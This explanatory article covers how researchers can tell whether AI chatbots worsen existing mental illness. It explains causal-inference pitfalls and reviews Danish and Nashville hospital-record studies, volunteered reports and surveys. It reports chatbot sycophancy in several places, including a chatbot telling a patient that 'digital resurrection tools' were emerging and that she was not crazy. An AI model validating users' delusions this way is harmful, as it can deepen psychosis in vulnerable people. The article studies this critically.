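# How to tell whether chatbots worsen existing mental illness

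## What it means for a chatbot to worsen an existing illness

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which predicts the words likely to come next using patterns learned from vast amounts of text. People with mental illness use chatbots for the same things as everyone else, and often for help with their illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, cite a survey in which nearly half of the chatbot users who reported a mental health condition had used a language model for psychological support.

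Newspapers, and more recently psychiatric journals, have described people whose delusions or mania appeared or deepened during intense conversation with a chatbot. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. These symptoms are mostly delusions, which are fixed false beliefs. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis". He says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the shorter term implies that AI directly causes the psychosis, "which may not be true".

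The debate includes both people with no psychiatric history and already-ill users, meaning people who had a diagnosed mental illness, or clear symptoms of one, before the chatbot use in question. Harm from a chatbot is harder to judge in already-ill users because they have bad months with or without one. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Danish review of clinical notes that found 38 patients with apparent harm from chatbot use, but a count of harmed users leaves out patients whose illness worsened in the same way without a chatbot.

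### One patient, two courses

A hypothetical patient with bipolar disorder talks to a chatbot for four hours a night throughout March and enters hospital in April. Saying that the chatbot worsened the illness implies that the patient would have been better in April if March had been the same but without the chatbot.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, built on Donald Rubin's work to put this into a form that statisticians still use. Every person has two potential outcomes: Y(with), the outcome after the exposure, and Y(without), the outcome after some alternative. The effect of the exposure on that person is the difference, Y(with) − Y(without). Since each person lives through only one of the two conditions, nobody can observe this difference, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Better instruments do not remove the problem, because even a complete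 chat log, a sleep tracker and a daily symptom diary would record only the April that happened.

Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to something else, and it is easy to leave that comparison vague when studying chatbots. Four hours with a chatbot might replace sleep, a phone call to a sister, or an online forum whose members share the delusion. The same conversations could be harmful compared with sleep but not compared with the forum. Researchers need to define the exposure, meaning the chatbot use whose effect they want to estimate, just as carefully, by specifying the product, the amount of use, its purpose and the period it covers. Even the product's name is not specific enough, because versions can differ. The patient whom Pierre and colleagues describe began with one version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, and found its successor, GPT-5, "much harder to manipulate".

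"Worse" also has more than one meaning. In UCSF (2026), Sarma suggests that some patients may have been going to fall ill anyway, and that because of the chatbot "either they got sick faster, or they got more sick". These effects need to be measured differently. Suppose a patient would have relapsed in June but, because of the chatbot, relapses in April. Researchers who count relapses up to the end of May will record a harm, but those who count up to December will record one relapse either way and miss the harm unless they also look at dates.

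Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to try both conditions on the same unit, one after the other. This assumes that the result does not depend on when the test takes place and that the first trial does not affect the second. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, so we can test it by flicking it on and off and watching the light. If the light had been flickering by itself all evening, the test would prove little.

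Symptoms of mental illness can come and go. Pierre and colleagues report on a 26-year-old woman, Ms. A, who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no earlier psychosis. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, and another sleepless night talking to ChatGPT, she became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. Her delusions resolved in hospital on antipsychotic medication. She later resumed using ChatGPT, and the delusions returned three months after the first episode. But her use of ChatGPT was not the only thing that had changed before the relapse. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant and antidepressant, and she had slept little because of air travel. She had also recently been through a psychotic episode, which was not true the first time.

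The other way round is to give up on the individual and compare averages. If some people have the exposure and others do not, the average outcome in the first group can stand in for Y(with) and the average in the second for Y(without). The difference estimates the average effect over a population, though never the effect on Ms. A. Everything then depends on how people came to be in one group or the other. When a coin toss decides, the groups differ only by chance at baseline, that is, before the exposure begins. When people decide for themselves, the gap between heavy users and the rest has two parts:

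observed gap = effect of heavy use on the heavy users + gap that would have existed anyway

The second part is the difference in Y(without) between the two groups, or how much worse the heavy users would have done than the other group if neither group had used the chatbot. This term causes most of the difficulty in this field.

### Chicken, egg, or both

Sarma calls the link between psychosis and chatbots a "chicken and egg" problem and lists three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of the illness, it might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, or it might worsen an illness in someone already susceptible. He illustrates the first with a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause of it.

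Chatbot users can have worse symptoms than non-users even if chatbots have no effect on their illness. Epidemiologists call one cause of this selection into use: people with certain traits or symptoms are more likely to take up a chatbot or to use it more. Chatbots are available at four in the morning, so they attract people who cannot sleep, and lonely people have more reason than most to keep talking to them. Another cause is reverse causation, in which worsening symptoms lead to more chatbot use. Someone becoming manic, for example, typically sleeps less and talks more, and both can increase the time they spend with a chatbot.

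Confounding occurs when a third factor raises both chatbot use and symptoms. Ms. A's doctors list several possible confounders: lost sleep, a prescribed stimulant, an existing mood disorder and what she called a longstanding predisposition to "magical thinking". Sleep loss is the clearest example because a night without sleep leaves more hours for chatting and is also a risk factor for psychosis. Chatbot use and symptoms would therefore rise together even if the chatbot had no influence.

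These categories overlap, and a single patient can fit all of them, but they are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. To account for selection, researchers need a good measure of how ill people were at baseline. To check for reverse causation, they need repeated measurements close enough together to show whether symptoms or chatbot use changed first. They can adjust for a confounder only if it was measured, and few data sets record both sleep and chatbot use for the same night.

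Chatbots may also have a real effect on the illness, and the usual suspected cause is sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. Ms. A's chatbot warned her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and that she was not crazy. Pierre and colleagues read the logs and concluded that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her first delusions. They are more doubtful about the second episode, which arose largely without its encouragement, and they allow that in cases like hers the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal". The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot contributed to the content of the delusion, but weaker evidence that she would have stayed well that night without it, since she had slept so little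 and was on a stimulant.

A chatbot can have a real effect on an illness even when other explanations, such as reverse causation, also hold. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then compounds the illness. Sarma describes a colleague's patient with health anxiety who tells ChatGPT about an ache and receives a sensible, reassuring answer, but enters the same prompt 20 times a day. Her anxiety produces the prompts, which is reverse causation. The repeated reassurance may also feed her anxiety, which would be a real effect, even though no single reply looks harmful. For patients like her, the useful question is how much worse the anxiety is than it would have been without the chatbot.

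### When the same exposure does more harm to some people

If chatbots have an effect, its size may differ between people with and without an existing mental illness. Such a difference is called effect modification, which *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) defines as the effect of one intervention varying across levels of a second variable. To detect it, researchers subtract the risk of deterioration without heavy chatbot use from the risk with heavy use, once among people who are already ill and once among people who are well. They then compare the two differences.

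Ill people may use chatbots more, which is a difference in exposure, and they deteriorate more often whatever they do, which is a difference in starting risk. Both differences are often mistaken for effect modification, but both could exist even if chatbots harmed nobody. In that case, a survey would still find that the people in the worst state were heavy users with a diagnosis, and a careless reader would conclude that chatbots are especially dangerous for patients.

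Effect modification also differs from causal interaction, although many researchers use the terms interchangeably. For effect modification, VanderWeele considers one intervention, on the exposure, and groups people by the second variable. For causal interaction, he considers interventions on both factors and asks whether changing them together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone.

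Knol and VanderWeele's *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* gives an example involving homeless adults with chronic illnesses. Suppose that a supportive housing programme has a larger effect on days in hospital for those with jobs, but only because people with jobs tend to have better mental health. Employment is then an effect modifier, and the programme would achieve more by concentrating on employed people. But finding jobs for the others would not make the housing work any better for them. Similarly, in an example from VanderWeele, hair colour could modify the effect of a blood-pressure drug by acting as a proxy for a gene, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works.

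If heavy chatbot use harms people with bipolar disorder more, the diagnosis may be like the gene, with the disorder itself causing the extra harm, or like hair colour, standing in for living alone and sleeping badly. Either way, doctors could use the diagnosis to decide whom to warn, and effect modification is enough for that purpose. Whether treating the disorder would also make the chatbot safer for the patient is a question about interaction, which takes more evidence to answer. Researchers studying either one need to account for confounders of chatbot use and deterioration, but those studying interaction must also account for confounders of the illness and deterioration, such as poverty or childhood trauma.

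Effect modification also matters when interpreting other people's results. An average from the general population applies to patients only if the effect is about the same in both groups, and *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* makes the general point that applying a finding from one population to another requires understanding effect modification. A large study of mostly healthy users could report an average effect near zero even if chatbots harmed a small group of patients in it.

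### First invented example: two scales that disagree

The size of an effect can mean either the risk difference, which is the risk with the exposure minus the risk without it, or the risk ratio, which is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The figures below are invented for a case in which the effect is real and nothing else distorts the comparison.

| Group | Risk of deterioration without heavy use | Risk with heavy use | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
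|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without an illness | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 |
| People with an illness | 20% | 24% | 4 points | 1.2 |

Heavy use raises healthy people's risk by half and the patients' risk by a fifth, so it is worse for healthy people as measured by the ratio. It is also correct to say that heavy use is eight times worse for the patients as measured by the difference, because they started from a risk 20 times as high.

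For public health the difference is the scale to use, since it counts people. If 1,000 healthy heavy users cut back, 5 of them avoid a deterioration. If 1,000 patients do, 40 avoid one. A clinic with time to counsel 1,000 people should therefore counsel the patients, and the ratios would have sent it to the wrong group. (The total burden is another matter, because it also depends on how many people are in each group. With these figures, healthy heavy users would suffer more deteriorations from chatbots overall if they outnumbered the ill ones by more than eight to one.)

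VanderWeele and Knol show the same reversal in real data on lung cancer in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. Among non-smokers, the risk was 0.11% without asbestos exposure and 0.67% with it, about six times as high. Among smokers, it was 0.95% without exposure and 4.5% with it, less than five times as high. But the absolute difference was larger for smokers, at 3.55 percentage points compared with 0.56 for non-smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

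Equal risk ratios can also mislead. VanderWeele and Knol discuss women with a clotting mutation called factor V Leiden, whose baseline risk of a venous blood clot is roughly seven times that of other women. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor in both groups, so they cause many more clots per woman among those with the mutation. The mutation therefore matters a great deal when choosing a contraceptive. Similarly, if a chatbot study found the same risk ratio in patients and in healthy users, patients could still need special caution.

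Knol and VanderWeele write that public health researchers have agreed for more than 30 years that the difference scale is preferable, but seldom act on it. In a sample of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, only one gave either of the two standard measures of interaction on that scale. They suspect that software is the reason. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome (the risk divided by one minus the risk) instead of the risks themselves. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when an outcome is rare but not when it is common, as deterioration is among psychiatric patients. In the invented table, the patients' odds ratio would be 1.26 and their risk ratio 1.2.

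Ratios are still useful for some questions. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on how developmental disorders emerge in children, accepts the difference scale for public health but prefers the ratio scale for studying mechanism, where an early risk factor creates a vulnerable group and a later factor acts on that group. Someone with a similar two-stage theory of psychosis might reasonably start from ratios. But anyone who reports "effect modification" should name the scale. As VanderWeele and Knol point out, if two factors both affect an outcome, there must be interaction on at least one scale, so the term alone tells readers little.

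### Second invented example: a harmless chatbot that looks dangerous

Now suppose that the chatbot has no effect on anyone in a study of 1,000 hypothetical patients. When the study begins, 200 of them are in the early stage of a relapse, though neither they nor the researchers know it. Half of these 200 use a chatbot heavily because they are already restless and sleeping badly, and 60% of the 200 will deteriorate. Of the other 800 patients, who are stable, a fifth are heavy users and 10% will deteriorate.

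| Patients | Heavy users | Of whom deteriorate | Other patients | Of whom deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In early relapse | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Stable | 160 | 16 (10%) | 640 | 64 (10%) |
| All | 260 | 76 (29.2%) | 740 | 124 (16.8%) |

Within each row of patients, heavy use makes no difference. In the bottom row, which is all the researchers can see, 29.2% of heavy users deteriorate, compared with 16.8% of the others. The whole gap of about 12 points comes from the second term of the equation above, because early relapse makes people more likely both to use the chatbot heavily and to deteriorate.

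Suppose the study also includes a comparison group without any illness. Nobody in this group is in early relapse, so nobody uses the chatbot more because they are about to deteriorate, and the risk is, say, 1% for heavy users and for everyone else. The gap between heavy users and others is then 12 percentage points among patients and zero among healthy people. Selection into use produces this whole difference, but it looks like effect modification, in which the chatbot is safe for most people and dangerous for the ill. Comparing risk ratios instead of risk differences would not expose the error, since the ratio is 1.7 among patients and 1 among healthy people.

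Researchers can address this by measuring early relapse at baseline and comparing patients with the same result. A perfect measure would eliminate the gap, but a mediocre one would only shrink it. Suppose an interview at the start identifies half of the relapsing patients, among heavy users and others alike, and the researchers set those 100 aside. Of the 900 who appear stable, 21.9% of heavy users still deteriorate, compared with 13.6% of the others. The researchers could truthfully write that they had accounted for baseline symptoms, yet they would still be reporting a harm that does not exist.

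Selection can also hide harm. If patients in early relapse used their chatbots less, just as some withdraw from their friends, heavy users would be healthier than the rest, and a chatbot that made patients worse might look harmless or even protective.

### Where the question came from

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the question in an August 2023 editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Trying ChatGPT had given him a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, he says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. According to PsyPost, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the machine confirms far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases, so he made up examples, such as a user convinced that a foreign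 intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. Users and their relatives then wrote to him, and he now says he is "quite certain" of a causal link, though he calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. He has proposed case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments with volunteers, but only the experiments could show what happens to similar people without the chatbot.

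## Danish and American hospital records

Two research groups, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched psychiatric records for patients whose illness worsened during chatbot use. These records have some advantages over newspaper stories because clinicians wrote them at the time, about patients they had examined, and without a study in mind. But searching them produces only a count of cases.

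### Thirty-eight patients in Aarhus

Østergaard carried out the Danish search with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (2026), uses records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Petrova describes the method in *AI and mental health* (2026). Between September 2022 and June 2025, staff wrote more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients. The researchers searched these for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently read the notes for signs that a chatbot had contributed to symptoms, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

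The researchers judged that 38 of the 126 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The largest group was 11 patients whose delusions worsened. In six cases, the chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five patients used chatbots to fixate on calorie counting, which worsened their existing eating disorders. A few had worsening mania, and others used chatbots compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers also found 32 patients whose use seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or finding company when lonely, and 20 who used chatbots to organise practical tasks.

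What patients would use instead of a chatbot probably depends on the kind of harm. A patient with an eating disorder could still get calorie counts from a packet or an app, so the chatbot may have added little. But a patient with a delusion would have few everyday alternatives that would agree with it all night.

### Twenty-eight patients in Nashville

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked only at psychosis. They searched notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville written from December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT's public release, to April 15, 2026. From 215,712 patients in mental health care, they selected those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and an AI-related keyword in their notes. Two raters discarded incidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

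| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (60.7%) | 27.5 |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (17.6%) | 29 |
| Delusions involving AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (28.6%) | 36.5 |

The researchers then classified the 28 cases of AI psychosis by the part the chatbot seemed to have played. In 18 it was an "amplifier", worsening existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the "object" of the delusion, and in three a "catalyst" that set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. The raters put no cases in another category, "coauthor", for harmful narratives that develop through repeated dialogue. That may be because they had only clinicians' notes, and seeing a delusion grow from one message to the next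 would usually require a chat log.

"Amplifier" is a causal judgement, because it implies the symptoms would have been milder without the chatbot. The raters agreed on the category in 83.3% of cases, but they could have made the same mistakes, and Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

Most of the 28 users were already mentally ill, even though 17 were in a first psychotic episode. Twenty-four had previously been treated as outpatients and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. At least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had therefore been outpatients and at least five had been in hospital, although some of that treatment may have been for early signs of the same episode. Like Ms. A, many of these patients had a mental illness before they first became psychotic.

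### What the counts leave out

Bergson and colleagues report that the prevalence of AI psychosis was 0.013%, or 28 of 215,712 patients. The larger number covers everyone in mental health care at Vanderbilt, including people with depression or insomnia who have never been psychotic, but only patients with a psychotic diagnosis could be among the 28. If 5% of the 215,712 had such a diagnosis (an invented figure), the rate among them would be 0.26%, or 20 times as high.

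To estimate how chatbots affect people with psychosis, researchers need to know how many use chatbots, how many don't, and how many in each group get worse. The hospital searches supply only part of one of these numbers, the count of users who got worse, so they can't show the risk for chatbot users.

Hospital notes may miss much of patients' chatbot use. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked new psychotherapy outpatients at a German clinic whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) said they had. In Aarhus, only 0.23% of patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the Germans answered in late 2025 and early 2026, while the Danish records begin before ChatGPT existed. But if just 3% of the Danish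 patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 1,600 people, and staff would have recorded chatbot use for fewer than one in ten of them.

Patients seldom volunteer that they use chatbots. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey that also covers young adults, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Among the students surveyed in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 42 had used chatbots for their mental health and had also been in treatment, and 35 of them had not told their therapist.

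Clinicians do not always ask about chatbot use, either, and the Danish services have no routine question about technology use. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, only a third of 97 professionals said they had encountered patients using AI for mental health. If 30% of patients use chatbots this way, as in the German clinic, fewer than one in a thousand clinicians with 20 patients would have none who do. Many of the other two-thirds had probably met such patients without knowing it.

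Records of chatbot use aren't missing at random, which makes the gaps matter more. Staff have more reason to write about a chatbot when a patient is getting worse. Suppose 1,000 patients use chatbots, the chatbots have no effect, and 100 of the patients deteriorate. If staff mention the chatbot for one in ten of those who deteriorate and one in a hundred of the others, the records will contain 10 users who got worse and 9 who stayed well. More than half of the recorded users will have deteriorated, although the true figure is 10%. At Vanderbilt, 28 patients had harmful use on record and 17 had neutral use, but those numbers don't show how dangerous the chatbots were.

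Østergaard calls his cases "the tip of the iceberg" because so much chatbot use goes unrecorded. He is very likely right that the notes miss many patients who seem to have been harmed. But Petrova points out that some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway, so the number of patients whom chatbots actually harmed could be lower than 38.

A team at South London and Maudsley, a mental health service, plans to count mentions of chatbots in the service's records and to review a set of records from people with psychosis. If staff also noted when patients started and stopped using chatbots, researchers could compare the same patient during periods with and without chatbot use.

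### Volunteered reports and OpenAI's figure

The Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts of harm through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Raters found delusions clearly described in 102 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Such accounts can include people who never saw a psychiatrist, whom a search of hospital records would miss. But the form was for people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the accounts cannot be used to estimate how often use ends well, and nobody could verify the diagnoses.

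The volunteers also seem to be a different group from the hospital patients. Raters judged that 44.9% of the accounts described a suspected first mental illness and only 11.4% a worsening of an existing one, a ratio of about four to one. At Vanderbilt, amplifiers outnumbered catalysts by six to one. The difference arises partly because hospital records contain few people without a psychiatric history, and partly because the web form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Only 8.9% of their accounts mention one, compared with 54.7% of the first-hand accounts. The raters also agreed poorly on what counted as a first illness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Neither source is a sound basis for concluding that chatbots mainly harm people who are already ill, or mainly people who were well.

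OpenAI, which can see the conversations themselves, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly users for early 2026, and 0.07% of them would be 630,000 people.

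This figure has a real denominator, but it includes everyone with signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with them. Someone with long-standing delusions could be included every week without getting worse. OpenAI also warns that detecting rare events produces false positives. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is having an emergency, and that the detector catches every such case but also wrongly flags six other users in every 10,000. It would flag 0.07% of users, and six out of seven flags would be false alarms.

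Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's are shares of messages and of weekly users. The Danish count of 38 in nearly 54,000 comes to 0.07%, which also matches an OpenAI estimate, but that match is no more meaningful. The choice of unit can greatly change how common the problem seems. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 15% of psychologists said that patients of theirs had developed delusional thinking associated with AI use, but each psychologist may see dozens of patients.

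### Why so many first episodes?

At Vanderbilt, 60.7% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 17.6% of those with neutral use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis "may confer particular vulnerability". Julia Sheffield, a co-author, offers a reason in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026): the first symptoms are confusing, and people turn to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers".

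Her explanation is plausible, but greater vulnerability would mean that chatbot use has a larger effect in one group than in the other (effect modification). Testing this requires comparing users with non-users both among people on the verge of psychosis and among people with an established illness, and the study included no non-users.

The comparison is also partly circular. The raters assigned patients to the AI psychosis group because their psychosis had worsened, and a first episode is a worsening by definition. A patient with stable schizophrenia who looks up recipes with a chatbot belongs in the neutral group because their psychosis has not worsened.

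The same pattern could appear even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose the notes mention chatbot use for 100 patients, of whom 30 are in a first episode, 20 are having a relapse and 50 are stable. If raters count the chatbot as harmful whenever a patient was deteriorating while using it, the harmful group will have 50 patients, 60% of them in a first episode, and the neutral group will have no first-episode patients. The real raters were more selective, since they put three first-episode patients in the neutral group, but the same bias would still raise the share of first-episode patients in the harmful group.

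The patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use are a somewhat better comparison group, because they too had psychotic symptoms. Only 28.6% of them were in a first episode. But their median age was nine years higher, and first episodes of psychosis are most common in young adults, who also use chatbots more. In the German clinic, the patients who had consulted a chatbot averaged 35 years old and the others 44. Age could therefore explain some or all of the difference. Some patients in this comparison group may also have used chatbots without anyone recording it.

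Sheffield's explanation also fits reverse causation. So does a survey by Buck and Maheux (2026), *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, which found heavier use among people at risk of psychosis. The chatbot might still make the symptoms worse, but the proportion of first episodes cannot show whether it does.

### Did GPT-4o make things worse?

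Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 (85.7%) date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers have documented that this model was sycophantic, so the timing suggests it may have contributed to these cases. Bergson and colleagues note the coincidence but say their study design cannot establish causation.

The study covers about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. If cases had occurred at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release, instead of the 24 that did. But chatbot use grew during the study. It begins the day after ChatGPT became available to the public, when hardly anyone was using it, and ends when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. Average use among Vanderbilt's patients could quite possibly have been about four and a half times as high after the release as before it, which alone would produce a split of 24 to 4, even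 if no model were more harmful than another.

Clinicians also became more aware of AI-related delusions. Psychiatric News reports that the Vanderbilt team began its study after clinicians noticed more patients with such delusions, and clinicians who have noticed a pattern are likely to ask about it and record it. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of a similar rise in the Danish notes.

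A case dated after May 2024 did not necessarily involve GPT-4o. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and by October 2025 its default model was GPT-5. A more precise test would focus on April 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The volunteered reports suggest a possible link, since most of those that date the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025. But Morrin and colleagues caution that this may merely reflect growing use. ChatGPT also gained a memory across conversations in April 2025. The web form opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent experiences.

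### What cases alone can tell

A case-only study needs no comparison group, since every participant has had the outcome, for example a psychotic episode. Researchers check whether an exposure and a vulnerability, here heavy chatbot use and an existing illness, occur together among these cases more often than chance would predict. Rundle, Bader and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research*, explain that the resulting odds ratio measures, on the ratio scale, how much the vulnerability changes the exposure's effect. This holds only if the exposure and the vulnerability are unrelated in the population the cases come from.

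The method began in genetics, where independence is often believable. Rundle and colleagues give the example of the gene NAT2, which may alter the effect of smoking on bladder cancer. Few people are likely to smoke more or less because of their version of it.

The invented risks from the earlier table of two scales (1% rising to 1.5% with heavy use in people without an illness, and 20% rising to 24% in people with one) show how the method works, and how it fails. Suppose that there are 100,000 people without an illness, of whom 20% are heavy users, and 10,000 with one. A researcher who sees only the people who deteriorate would find these numbers:

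| People who deteriorate | Heavy users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Without an illness | 300 | 800 |
| With an illness, if 20% of all ill people are heavy users | 480 | 1,600 |
| With an illness, if 40% of all ill people are heavy users | 960 | 1,200 |

When 20% of both populations are heavy users, the case-only odds ratio is (480 ÷ 1,600) ÷ (300 ÷ 800), or 0.8. This equals the ratio of the two risk ratios, 1.2 ÷ 1.5, and the researcher can find it without studying anyone who stayed well. But when ill people are twice as likely as others to be heavy users, the same calculation gives 2.1, even though the chatbot's effects have not changed. The chatbot then appears to multiply risk far more in ill people than in healthy ones, when it actually multiplies risk less in ill people.

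Moon and Kim (2022), in *Case-only approach applied in environmental epidemiology*, give a correction that amounts to dividing the result by the odds ratio between exposure and vulnerability in the whole population. Here that ratio is 2.67, and dividing 2.1 by 2.67 gives 0.8 again. To calculate the ratio, though, the researcher must know how common heavy use is among ill people and among healthy people, and hospital records lack this information.

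Chatbot use is probably not independent of mental illness. In the survey of young Americans, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. Rundle and colleagues doubt that the independence assumption often holds for behaviour that follows social patterns. They analysed pedestrians killed by cars to see whether age changes the danger of walking after drinking, but drinking varies with age in the general population, so the result was probably uninterpretable. Researchers can adjust for whatever links the two factors if they can identify and measure it. For chatbot use and mental illness, the links might include loneliness, unemployment and poor sleep, which hospital records are unlikely to cover consistently.

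Even if independence holds, a case-only study cannot show whether chatbots do harm. A result of 2 could mean that they double the risk for ill people and have no effect on others, or that they have no effect on ill people and halve the risk for everyone else. The result also doesn't measure risk differences. In the invented example, the difference is larger for ill people even though the case-only result is below 1. Vanderbilt's 28 cases cannot be used for such an analysis because all of them involved chatbot use. Researchers would have to find out, for every psychotic episode at the hospital, whether the patient had been using a chatbot.

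### Caution without proof

Østergaard urges caution, saying in Aarhus University's *New research* that "we now know enough to say that use of AI chatbots is risky" for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. According to the university's announcement, the study does not document a direct causal relationship. In their abstract, he and his co-authors say only that some patients "would likely benefit from reduced/no use" of chatbots in their current form.

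These positions are compatible. A psychiatrist can advise a patient on a reasonable suspicion of harm, without proof of causation, if the advice has little downside for the patient. Østergaard's suspicion rests on chatbots' known sycophancy as well as on the count. If a chatbot has been agreeing with a patient's paranoia, it is sensible to ask the patient to stop using it, even if the paranoia might have deepened anyway.

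Lonely patients who find the chatbot good company, as some in Aarhus seemed to, lose more by following the advice. How much more is uncertain, because patients' own accounts are mixed. Diel and colleagues found that chatbot users generally rated the experience positively, but of the 121 who had turned to one in a personal crisis, 82 said it had not helped.

Østergaard also wants governments to regulate chatbots instead of leaving companies to decide whether their products are safe. The records support his point that somebody other than the companies should check. They are less useful for deciding what the rules should be. A regulator would have to weigh the patients who are harmed against those who benefit, and the Aarhus counts of 38 and 32 include only patients whose chatbot use somebody happened to write down.

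## Two surveys of chatbot use, depression and psychosis risk

Hospital records leave out most of the people needed for a fair comparison, namely those who use chatbots and stay well and those who get worse without using one. A survey of the public can include both groups. But participants report their chatbot use and their symptoms at the same time, so researchers cannot tell which came first.

### Depression among daily AI users

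In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 adults from April and May 2025. Participants said how often they used AI, from never to several times a day. The question covered AI in general, but asking about "generative AI" instead gave nearly the same answers. Participants also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks, with a total score from 0 to 27. Doctors usually treat a score of 10 or more as at least moderate depression and a reason to refer someone for treatment.

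Just over half of the participants had never used AI, and 10.3% used it at least once a day. Of these daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Daily users tended to be younger, richer, better educated and male. After adjusting for demographic differences, Perlis and colleagues found that daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in who took part, was 1.15 to 1.46.

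Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it every day scored 1.08 points higher for depression on average, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Scores did not keep rising among the most frequent users, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that they fell. This counts slightly against a harmful effect, because if AI use caused depression, the people who used it most would probably have the most symptoms. It counts only slightly because frequency is a crude measure of dose. Someone who asks ten quick questions at work counts as a heavier user than someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night, and people often misjudge how much they use AI. The result also counts slightly against selection into use, because if depression drew people to AI, the most frequent users should also have the most symptoms.

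One point on the PHQ-9 is a small difference, about the same as having one of the nine symptoms on several days instead of not at all. But an average difference of one point could mean that every daily user is one point worse off or that one in ten is 10 points worse off, and the second possibility would matter much more to a psychiatrist.

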